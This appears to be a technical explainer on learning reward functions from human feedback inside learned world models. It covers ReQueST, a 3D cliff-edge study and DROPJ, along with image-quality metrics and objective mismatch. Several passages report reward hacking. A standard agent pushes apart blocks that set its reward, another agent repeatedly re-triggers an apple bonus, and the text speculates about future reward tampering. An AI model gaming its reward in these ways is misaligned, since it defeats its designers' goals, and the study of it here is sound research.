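# What Fidelity a Learned World Model Needs for Safe Reward Learning

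## Learning a reward function inside a learned simulator

Reward learning fits a numerical objective to human judgements, so that a machine can work towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Usually people judge things the machine has already done. Where some of those things could injure someone or wreck equipment, developers can first build a simulator from recorded experience, called a world model, and let people judge what happens inside it. This takes the dangerous part of the learning out of the real world, but everything learned afterwards depends on how well the simulator matches reality. No learned simulator matches it everywhere, so developers need to know which mismatches matter.

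### States, actions, returns, and a delivery cart

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The environment's dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. An observation may not reveal the full state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the example of an image of a door that could come from many different places. A policy therefore often needs past observations as well as the latest one.

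The running example is an invented one, in which a delivery cart can reach its destination by two routes. The edge route runs along an unguarded drop. Arriving earns a reward of 10, but 5 trips in 100 end in a fall, which has a reward of −100. The inner route is slower, earns 6 and carries no risk. The edge route earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so the inner route is better. If the probability of a fall is p, the edge route earns 10 − 110p on average, which is less than 6 when p is above about 0.036.

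These averages are expected returns. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts as 0.86. The discount can be read as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run ends there. The agent can then expect about 1/(1 − γ) more steps. This is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards matter much to the return. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with approximate models, calls it the "effective planning horizon". If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. Rewards past the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value. The cart's trips are short enough to leave discounting out of the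 calculations.

### Why not learn from real falls?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how bad an outcome is by experiencing it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to drive off a cliff to learn not to. The cart would have to make about a thousand edge trips and fall about fifty times for its estimate of the fall rate to be two standard errors above the break-even rate of 0.036.

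Asking people helps with a different problem, which is that many goals are hard to write as code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg, a task nobody knows how to express as a function of the robot's sensor readings. They learned the reward from people who compared short clips of the agent's behaviour. But the agent had to produce that behaviour first, which it did in Atari games and a physics simulator, where nothing could break. On a real robot, a person can mark a state as unsafe only after the robot has been in it. Leike and Reddy (2019) raise this objection to the earlier feedback methods as a group in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

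A supervisor can watch the whole of training and block dangerous actions, but Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, think this would typically be an infeasible burden. Much of the safe reinforcement learning literature instead constrains the agent, but assumes that someone has already supplied a good reward function. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which shows people hypothetical behaviour generated by a learned model so that the agent can learn about a trap without entering it.

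### The world model

A world model takes a history and a chosen sequence of actions, and predicts what follows. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists three properties that set it apart from other predictors: its output depends on the actions, it can run for many steps by taking its own predictions as input, and something downstream uses those predictions to make decisions. The dependence on actions matters because a video generator can continue a driving scene convincingly while ignoring the steering wheel, and nobody could learn to steer from it. *World Model for Robot Learning*, by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), does not count a model as a world model if its only merit is plausible video.

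A rollout is a sequence that the world model generates. In an open-loop rollout, the actions are fixed in advance. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy chooses each action based on the states generated so far, so an early error can also change later actions.

Some world models predict the pixels of camera images directly. Others compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how that list changes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, while latent states typically hold between 32 and 256. According to Zidan and colleagues, a pixel model keeps all the information in the image but uses capacity on textures and lighting that don't affect any decision, while a latent model takes less compute to run over many steps. But if the compression loses an object's position or speed, the model's predictions will be uninformative even if its latent dynamics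 are accurate.

A planner can work without images. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, never reconstructs one. But people cannot judge a list of 32 numbers, so a latent model needs a decoder to learn a reward from them. A decoder is a network that turns latent states back into images, and Kazantzidis and colleagues use one to make the clips their users watch. The decoder adds its own errors. For example, a latent state might encode that one of the cart's wheels is over the edge while the decoded image blurs that part.

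Rare hazards also matter when choosing between a deterministic and a stochastic world model. A deterministic model gives one next state for each state and action, while a stochastic model gives a distribution over several. According to Zidan and colleagues, deterministic models often average over the possible futures or commit to one with too much confidence. If the cart's model always outputs the most likely outcome, it will never generate a fall, because the cart is always more likely to stay on the ledge. The model would still predict about 95 in 100 edge trips correctly, and its images could be excellent.

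### The reward model

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores states or behaviour. Developers train it on human feedback, which can be comparisons between clips or scores for them.

Comparison is the method of Christiano and colleagues. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Write r̂(s, a) for the network's score for taking action a in state s, and R(A) for the sum of those scores over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

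P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Equal totals give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the gap between two players predicting who wins. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)]

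in which μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. People also slip now and then, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

Only differences in score enter the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that adding the same constant to every item's score changes no prediction. Comparisons also may not show how bad a very bad outcome is. Suppose raters compare clips of the cart and always rank a safe edge trip above an inner trip, and an inner trip above a fall. A reward model that sets the penalty for a fall at 50 fits those choices as well as one that sets it at 100, because in both cases the formula gives the inner trip a probability indistinguishable from 1. But at 50 the edge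 route is worth 7 and becomes the right choice, as it does at any penalty below 70. So a reward model can get every comparison right and still send the cart along the edge, even if the simulator makes no errors.

Kazantzidis and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the user attach a reason to each choice. They suggest giving an ordinary preference μ = 0.75, which the formula satisfies with a gap of about 1.1, and giving a preference μ = 1 when the other clip is unsafe, which keeps widening the gap. This separates unsafe clips from merely worse ones but doesn't measure how much worse they are.

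In principle, direct scores carry more information about the size of a reward. Reddy and colleagues ask for a label on each transition (good, neutral or unsafe), train a classifier to predict the label, and compute the reward as the probability-weighted average of three constants. The designer chooses the constants and so decides how bad "unsafe" is. Rahtz and colleagues had contractors draw a curve along each 50-frame clip, giving the reward at every moment on a scale from −1 to 1, and fitted a network to the curves by regression. If a fall is ten times as bad as an edge delivery is good, a rater who draws the fall at −1 would have to draw the delivery at 0.1 to keep the proportions.

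### Four steps, and where simulator error gets in

Put together, the method runs as follows.

1. Train the world model on recorded experience. The recordings can come from random actions or from careful human operators, and they need no rewards attached.
2. Generate clips with it. The actions can be random, or an optimiser can look for clips that the current reward model scores very high, very low or uncertainly. Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person steer inside the simulator for a few minutes instead.
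3. Collect human feedback on the clips and fit the reward model. Some systems alternate between this step and the previous one until the people involved are satisfied.
4. Use both models to choose actions, either by planning at deployment or by training a policy in the simulator beforehand.

Planning here usually means model predictive control. The agent tries many action sequences in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, carries out the beginning of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Rahtz and colleagues' agent compares 128 sequences of 100 steps each, with γ = 0.99, so its plans are as long as its effective horizon. Training a policy beforehand is also practical now. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, with rewards from the recordings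 rather than from raters.

The whole procedure is safe only if its first step, collecting the recordings, is safe, and Reddy and colleagues concede that random exploration may visit unsafe states. Careful recordings avoid that but contain little about hazards. Twenty recorded edge trips have a 36 per cent chance of including no falls, and a cautious operator may never take the edge route. The simulator must then extrapolate what happens at the edge.

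Such errors can do harm at three places, the first of which is the clips that people judge. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which one simulated path reaches the goal in seven steps and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall. A rater asked which path does the task better may well pick the impossible one, and the reward model then learns to favour it. In the cart example, harm can occur even if the raters make no mistake. If the simulator never generates a fall, they see quick, safe trips along the edge and rightly like them, but the reward model has no example of a fall to learn from, so its score for one is a guess.

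The optimiser then searches for a high-scoring policy. Suppose the reward model is perfect but the simulator puts the chance of a fall at 0.01 instead of 0.05. The edge route is worth 8.9 in the simulator, so the optimiser chooses it, but in reality the cart earns 4.5. Because the optimiser keeps the best-scoring of many behaviours, it tends to select ones that the simulator overrates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this model exploitation, in which the policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and collects predicted reward from them.

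An agent that plans at deployment relies on the simulator again, and the simulator's errors now have real consequences. Frequent replanning from fresh observations corrects slow drift, but it can't undo a fall. Reddy and colleagues' planner applies the reward model to the average predicted next state, which can be a state that never occurs. If a cart is predicted to stay on a ledge nineteen times in twenty and end up at the bottom otherwise, the average is a cart slightly below the ledge, and it is unclear whether the reward model would penalize that state. A system that plans without first training a policy also risks model exploitation at this stage, because the planner does its own search.

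The same simulator is usually used for labelling, optimisation and planning, so its errors in the three are not independent. If it generates no falls at the edge, people have none to label, the optimiser is not penalised for taking the edge route, and the planner does not forecast a fall at deployment. Finding the problem requires comparing the simulator with real outcomes, because more labels on the same clips would not reveal it.

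## Three systems that learned rewards this way, and how good their simulators were

Three projects have used the full procedure, from recordings to a working agent, in tasks that contained hazards: ReQueST in 2019, a much larger version of it in 2022, and a method called DROPJ in 2026. Each produced a safer agent than the baseline methods did. The simulators ranged from a handwritten formula to a video model with 50 million parameters, and only the DROPJ project deliberately made a simulator worse to test the effect on the agent's safety.

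### Choosing what to ask about

ReQueST is short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". A query is a generated trajectory that a person labels. The ideal query is the one whose answer most improves the final agent, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task, because it means averaging over everything the agent might go on to do. Reddy and colleagues instead search for trajectories that score highly on one of four simpler measures:

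- disagreement between several copies of the reward model, since a label is most useful where they differ
- high predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of
- low predicted reward, which adds examples of hazards that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches
- distance from everything already labelled

For each measure J, an optimiser looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

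J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the world model, and λ sets how heavily implausibility counts against it. With λ = 0, the trajectory can jump between states that no action connects. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the optimiser chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the world model supplies everything that follows. The higher λ is, the more the queries depend on the learned dynamics.

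ReQueST's clearest safety result comes from a task in which a point moves around a square containing a goal and a trap. During training the point starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could get feedback only on states they had actually visited. Neither learned about the trap during training, and their agents failed in 75 per cent of test runs. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

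The high-reward queries also exposed an error in this task. In the initial demonstrations, the goal lay up and to the right of neutral ground, so the reward model extrapolated and assigned high reward to the far corner. The optimiser then generated a query at that corner, and the label "neutral" corrected this error before any agent had acted on it.

But this task had no learned simulator. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand: the next position is the current position plus the chosen velocity, with a little noise. They also set λ to 0 and limited each query to a single jump from the starting corner to any position in the square. The optimiser could therefore query a position inside the trap without a model having to predict how the point would get there. They describe the set-up as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should perform best. The result shows that the search finds a hazard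 when the simulator can represent it, but not how accurate a learned simulator would have to be.

The generator had a similar advantage in another of their tasks, recognising handwritten digits. Reddy and colleagues trained the image generator on all ten digits, although the agent saw only 5 to 9 in training and was tested on 0 to 4.

Reddy and colleagues did use a learned world model for Car Racing, a video game with a top-down view of a track, and trained it on recordings of random driving. When the optimiser was free to choose the states, it produced clips that people could not have interpreted, even at high values of λ. They therefore started every clip from a real recorded state and let the world model generate the rest (λ = ∞), which gave the best results. Of the four measures, low predicted reward mattered most here, because clips of the car leaving the road were otherwise rare.

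ReQueST earned clearly more reward than the comparison methods in Car Racing, but Reddy and colleagues measured only total reward, which added 10 for each new patch of road and subtracted 1 for each step off the road. An agent could therefore score well while often leaving the road. This means that all of ReQueST's safety results come from a task without a learned simulator. In every task, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so no person had to interpret a blurred or distorted frame.

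ReQueST, which uses hypothetical behaviour, did better than the methods that used real experience when the agent would later meet something it was unlikely to come across in training. When the digit and navigation agents faced the same starting conditions in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than those methods, and sometimes did worse.

### A video model of a cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the programs with people and the simple tasks with a three-dimensional one. The agent sees an arena in first person and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward the environment sends it, and moving them would be tampering with that reward.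 The arena is a computer game that stands in for reality, so the researchers could count the agent's actual falls without anyone getting hurt.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording about 15,000 short runs, roughly 10 million frames. They were asked to explore as widely as they could without falling or touching the blocks, and to collect apples only some of the time. The world model learned to predict 96-by-72-pixel images up to 150 steps after the last real frame, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. Training on distant frames as well as the next one helped it stay coherent over long rollouts. Feedback took much less time than recording. One contractor drew 500 reward curves on randomly generated clips in eight hours, and another 200 curves, for clips the optimiser had chosen for high or low predicted reward, took two hours.

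In the cliff-edge version, the resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half its runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent without a world model collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. Rahtz and colleagues report 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training for ReQueST, all of them mistakes the contractors made while recording.

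The comparison somewhat favors ReQueST. The standard agent's penalty for a fall was only 1 point, equal to the reward for one apple, because the agent failed to learn the task with penalties of 5 or 10. It was also not designed to explore safely. Rahtz and colleagues say a comparison with a method that learns a safety constraint would be valuable, but they did not run one.

When there were red blocks, the standard agent pushed them as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it hardly collected any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. Its reward came from the reward model, so moving the blocks didn't increase it, and the contractors had marked being close to them as bad. The agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smallest arena, where they were hard to avoid on the way to the apples.

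In the simulator's output, apples flickered in and out of existence as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the simulator put them in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues started every run in that version with the agent facing them. The reward model's output rose and fell as the apples flickered, and in rare cases it failed to respond to an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor simulator fidelity also caused most of the reward model's mistakes.

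Another failure came from a hand-written bonus rather than the simulator. Rahtz and colleagues had added a bonus of 100 for eating an apple, which the agent received whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped sharply. The agent sometimes collected it by walking up to an apple, turning away, and turning back to do it again.

These flaws seem to have hurt the agent's apple collecting more than its safety, probably because an apple covers only a few pixels, while the edge of the arena is large and fixed. Squared pixel error weights every pixel equally, so a model trained on it tends to get large, stable features right first. The hazard in this task was such a feature, but a small hazard would probably have shimmered as the apples did.

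### Pixel error against data, apples against labels

Rahtz and colleagues say that performance degrades smoothly when the models have less data. Their evidence for the simulator is its prediction error. They trained 20 simulators on different amounts of data, up to 100,000 runs of random actions, and discarded one that failed to train. Error on unseen runs fell smoothly as the data grew, roughly as a power law. Their evidence for the reward model is the number of apples collected, which rises with the number of reward curves and levels off at about 250 curves.

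Neither chart links simulator quality to safety. The error curve shows how much data it takes to reduce pixel error, but Rahtz and colleagues report no agent's results for its 19 models, so a developer cannot tell whether lower error would prevent falls. They measured the effect of fewer reward curves by counting apples, not falls. In an appendix, they read the error curve as flattening near 100,000 runs. The model trained on the most data still produced some of the same artefacts, so they suspect that its architecture was the main limit.

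They had hoped to test the agent inside the simulator before releasing it, but the simulator did not stay coherent for a whole run or match the arena closely enough. So they chose the reward model's settings by trying agents in the real arena, and they note that nobody could do this where a fall would matter. The 3-to-20-fold figure counts only the contractors' slips, so it excludes any falls during this tuning.

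### Training without a recorded fall

In the experiment most directly relevant to fidelity, Rahtz and colleagues repeated the whole procedure after removing every contractor recording that contained an unsafe state. They trained a new world model on the remaining recordings, had people draw new reward curves on its clips, and trained a new reward model. The agent's safety in the test did not change significantly with either the cliff edge or the blocks.

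This is compatible with the worry that a simulator without falls leaves people nothing to label, because the contractors didn't need to see a fall. They were told to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and never to draw a mildly negative value. The reward model therefore learned to give low scores to approaching the edge, which appears in plenty of safe recordings. The simulator had to show where the edge was and how the agent's movements brought it closer, but what happened after the agent went over didn't affect the score.

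The delivery cart could use the same kind of label. If raters mark any position on the ledge as unsafe, the cart takes the inner route whether or not the simulator can generate a fall. At 5 falls in 100 trips, that is the right decision. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the edge route would be worth 8.9 and the inner route 6, so taking the inner route would lose 2.9 a trip. With a wide safety margin, the agent doesn't need an accurate model of the accident, but it has to give up whatever lies inside the margin. In the blocks version, the margin sometimes lay across the path to the apples.

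### A person at the wheel

Kazantzidis and colleagues designed DROPJ ("Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications") partly because ReQueST's search for queries is slow. In their version of Car Racing, the computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce one 50-step clip. The best ReQueST models used 45 to 75 clips, so the person giving feedback would have waited about two and a half to four hours. In DROPJ, a person drives inside the simulator with the arrow keys, occasionally leaving the road on purpose, and produces all the material in ten 30-second runs.

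To isolate the effect of this change, Kazantzidis and colleagues used the same good, neutral and unsafe labels with both kinds of clip. The person's clips scored 25.6 on a measure of diversity, against 14.4 for the optimiser's. The resulting agents also earned more reward, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.06, with ten test runs each). Both kinds of agent spent about the same amount of time on the grass. A few kinds of state appeared only in the optimiser's clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise, although rare situations may matter most in a safety-critical task. They suggest adding a round or two of ReQueST's search where there is computing time for it.

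Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) present MoP-RL in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. The system plans by sampling many action sequences in the simulator and resampling around the best ones, then asks for preferences between rollouts this search has already produced. In a simple maze, it reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, a method without a world model, needed 200. These counts exclude 1,000 runs used to train MoP-RL's simulator and 150 that PEBBLE used for preliminary exploration, so MoP-RL needs less real experience overall only if the same simulator is used to learn several people's preferences. All the preferences came from a program that never made mistakes. Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work.

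DROPJ's main safety result is that its agent drove more safely when people gave reasons for their preferences. A person compared 500 pairs of short clips in a little over an hour, first saying whether each clip was safe and choosing between them only if both were. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues), an earlier conference paper on the same system, reports the averages. With preferences alone, the agent earned a reward of 2,423 and spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on the grass or kerb. With reasons as well, it earned 2,097 and stayed on the road, slowing down for turns that the other agent took too fast. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with access to the true reward, earned about 2,800 but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

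The result is sensitive to the weight given to a safety reason. With the target probability for ordinary preferences held at 0.75, the share of steps on the grass was 51 per cent when the target for preferring a safe clip to an unsafe one was 0.6, 19 per cent at 0.75, 12 per cent at 0.9 and 0 at 1. The step from 0.9 to 1 matters because training keeps widening the score gap between safe and unsafe clips only when the target is 1.

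A second person then answered the same questions. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on 2 per cent of those that included an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the rest. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the simulator had produced nonsense and others because the comparison was ambiguous, so the low disagreement rate applies only to clips that were clear enough to judge. An agent trained on the second person's answers earned 2,086 and also stayed off the grass. In a separate test, Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers. The agent kept to the road almost as well when 60 per cent of the answers about two safe clips were wrong, but its performance broke down when more than about 15 per cent of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

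A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and no setting of the weights avoided every hazard. If the grass had a slightly higher weight than the potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit potholes more often, and the reverse setting had the opposite effect. Lowering the weight on collisions with other cars also made the agent hit more potholes, because a collision often pushed its car into one. These trade-offs come from the weights, but the agent also occasionally touched the grass on tracks without obstacles, which Kazantzidis and colleagues attributed to the simulator's poor rendering of the kerb.

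### Six hundred recordings, then twenty-five, then ten

Kazantzidis and colleagues call a simulator sufficiently good if it captures the dynamics well enough to support planning. In practice, they added recordings until the prediction error on held-out data stopped improving and the generated clips looked right, which took 600 recordings of 1,000 steps each, including some of deliberately bad driving. They then trained two worse simulators, one on 25 recordings and one on 10, and repeated the driving and the feedback in each. No other experiment in the three projects varies the simulator's quality and measures the agent's safety.

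With 25 recordings, the simulator could barely reproduce a turn. The agent trained on preferences with reasons still lost only a little reward and spent only slightly more time on the grass, while the agent trained on plain preferences got noticeably worse. With 10 recordings, both agents failed because they could no longer produce useful plans by planning in the simulator.

Prediction error and safety were therefore only loosely related over a wide range. The first 25 recordings were enough for a fairly safe agent, and the other 575 improved the predictions much more than the driving. The fidelity the agent needed also depended on the type of feedback, since reasons compensated for some of the simulator's faults.

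Short plans and recoverable mistakes made this easier. The planner looked 15 steps ahead, carried out 4 of them, and then started again from a real image, so errors had little time to build up. Rahtz and colleagues' agent carried out 50 steps between observations. A car that strayed onto the grass could also drive back. Using fewer recordings worsened the image encoder, the dynamics and the clips that people judged all at once, so the experiment cannot separate the causes of the breakdown. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the version with obstacles normally needed more recordings.

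They also changed the game's colours after training. The agent coped when either the grass or the road changed colour, but did much worse when both did. They attribute this to the reward model having learned to treat grey as road and green as grass. A simulator that predicted the recoloured track perfectly would not have fixed the reward model's mistake.

All the DROPJ results, including the safety figures, come from only ten test runs per agent. Ten runs without touching the grass are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an agent that touches it in one run out of four.

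### Hazards that give warning

Labelling the approach to a hazard works only when the approach is gradual enough to label. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the grip opens, and it breaks almost immediately afterwards. People have no near-drop to mark as bad, so the simulator must predict the drop itself, which careful recordings do not contain. They suggest recording a robot that drops plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises. Another option is to reward the agent strongly enough for carrying the cup properly that it never tries anything else, but they expect this to fail where the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

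Kazantzidis and colleagues face the same limit. Their simulator learned from real but harmless excursions onto the grass. For a real cliff, they propose treating positions close to it as unsafe, so that people can record the approach under controlled conditions. This again works only if a camera can see the hazard's surroundings and a careful operator can visit them.

People must also be able to recognise the danger. Anyone can see a car on the grass or an agent at the edge of a platform. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise danger in present tasks, but that this may be too strong an assumption for future systems, which could tamper with their own reward in ways people don't notice. A more accurate simulator would not help there, because people would approve of the tampering even in an accurate clip.

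All three projects also used simple, game-like worlds, and none used a real robot. Rahtz and colleagues doubt that their data requirements would carry over to a task such as loading a dishwasher. For helicopter aerobatics, they expect general exploration would not be enough, because the simulator would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves, which few pilots can supply.

In these tasks, danger also depended almost entirely on position, and an agent one step back from the edge did not fall. The cart's problem is different if the ledge is loose in places that look sound. Then the 5 trips in 100 that end in a fall look like the other 95 until the ground gives way, so labels on the approach can't be used to distinguish them. Deciding correctly whether to use the ledge requires a simulator that puts the chance of a fall on the correct side of 0.036. None of the three projects tested whether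 a learned simulator can estimate such a probability accurately enough.

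## What image-quality scores measure, and what they miss

Developers most often grade a video simulator by comparing its images with recorded ones, mainly using PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and FVD. These scores are easy to compute and need no robot, but they don't show whether the simulator's estimate of the cart's chance of falling is above or below 0.036.

### Comparing a frame with its recording

The simplest comparison starts the simulator from a real frame, feeds it the recorded actions, and subtracts each predicted pixel from the real one. The mean of the squared differences is the mean squared error, or MSE. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

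PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

so halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels, and higher is better.

Suppose a fixed camera films the cart in greyscale frames of 96 by 72 pixels, and 20 of the 6,912 pixels show whether a wheel is over the edge. One simulator gets those 20 pixels wrong by 0.5 each and every other pixel right. Another puts every object in the right place but makes the whole image brighter by 0.1.

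| Error | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels wrong by 0.5 | 0.0007 | 31.4 dB |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 0.0100 | 20.0 dB |

The lighting error counts about 14 times as much as the wheel error, although it would not change anyone's label. Averaging over frames and clips dilutes the wheel error further. If the wheel is over the edge only in the 5 trips in 100 that end in a fall, and only in the last 10 of their 50 frames, then a simulator that never shows the wheel over the edge has an average MSE of 0.000007. A simulator that gets every fall right but makes its images brighter by one grey level in 255 has a higher MSE.

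Squared error can also penalise a simulator for generating falls at the correct rate. Suppose 5 per cent of trips end in a fall, the opening frames don't reveal which, and e is the error when one clip shows a fall and the other doesn't. A simulator that never generates falls is wrong only on the trips where a fall was recorded, so its average error is 0.05e. A correct simulator generates falls in 5 per cent of its clips, but usually not for the same trips, so it mismatches the recording with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 and its average error is 0.095e. A simulator that always outputs a weighted average of the two futures, in which the fallen cart appears faintly, has the lowest error, 0.0475e.

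SSIM, the structural similarity index, is less sensitive to lighting. It slides a small window over both images, typically 11 by 11 pixels, and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness in each image's window, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows. Brightening a mid-grey image by 0.1 lowers SSIM only to about 0.98. If the 20 wheel pixels form a 5-by-4 block, only 210 of the 5,332 windows touch it, so the average would still be 0.96 even if the similarity fell to zero in all 210.

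LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a network trained to recognise objects, usually AlexNet or VGG, and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. It matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixel values does. But two frames that differ only in the position of one wheel look alike to people, so LPIPS can miss the difference.

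All these scores depend on timing as well as appearance. *PlayGen2* (2026), a paper on generated game worlds, notes that frame-by-frame scores reflect diverging trajectories as well as differences in appearance. If the simulated cart runs a fraction of a second late, every frame can score badly even though a rater would reach the same conclusion.

### Comparing collections of images or videos

FID (Fréchet inception distance) doesn't match individual frames. It runs all the real frames and all the generated frames through an image classifier called Inception, which turns each frame into 2,048 numbers. It then compares the means m and covariances C of the two collections:

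FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. The score treats each frame separately, so shuffling the frames within every video leaves it unchanged. FVD (Fréchet video distance) applies the same formula to whole videos, usually representing each video by 400 numbers from I3D, a network trained to recognise human activities. According to Zidan and colleagues, FVD captures coarse temporal coherence as well as image quality.

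Neither score measures whether a video matches the action that led to it. A simulator that ignored the steering but generated edge trips and inner trips in the right proportions could have a perfect FVD. Rare outcomes also have little effect on the score. Leaving out the 5 per cent of clips with falls moves the mean by a twentieth of the distance between the average fall clip and the average of the other clips, so the first term of the formula grows by only 1/400 of the square of that distance.

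FVD scores from different papers may not be comparable. *GeniWorld* (2026) computes FVD from Inception features rather than I3D features, and *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compresses both the generated and reference videos before extracting features.

Some benchmarks add scores that need no recording, such as a network's estimate of how attractive or sharp a frame looks. Others measure consistency by comparing each frame with the first frame and the previous one, which favours videos where little happens. Smoothness between frames is also a weak test of whether the simulated world stays consistent. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish coherence of the sequence from consistency of the underlying world. A clip can be coherent from frame to frame even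 if the drop beside the ledge gradually turns into solid floor.

### Objective mismatch

The problem predates video simulators. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the name "objective mismatch" for training a model on one objective and then relying on it for another. Developers usually fit a dynamics model to maximise the likelihood it assigns to the next recorded state:

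Σ log p(next state | state, action)

Likelihood gives every recorded transition the same weight, whether or not a decision depends on it. It does not include reward, which a planner then uses the model to maximise.

Lambert and colleagues compared models' likelihood scores with the reward their planners earned on two simulated tasks with simple numerical states. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running two-legged figure. When likelihood was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. When it was measured on data covering the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend. How well likelihood predicts reward therefore depends on the data used to measure it.

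They also built a model that predicted well but worked badly for control. They started with a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. A test of likelihood would therefore not catch such a model, though the result doesn't show how often one would arise in ordinary training, because they used an optimiser to search for it.

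As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but the planner did worse if the training data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model was not robust to small deviations. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and someone still learning the reward does not know it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies, including value equivalence, which defines a model as accurate if it gives the same value estimates as the real environment.

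### Video simulators in use

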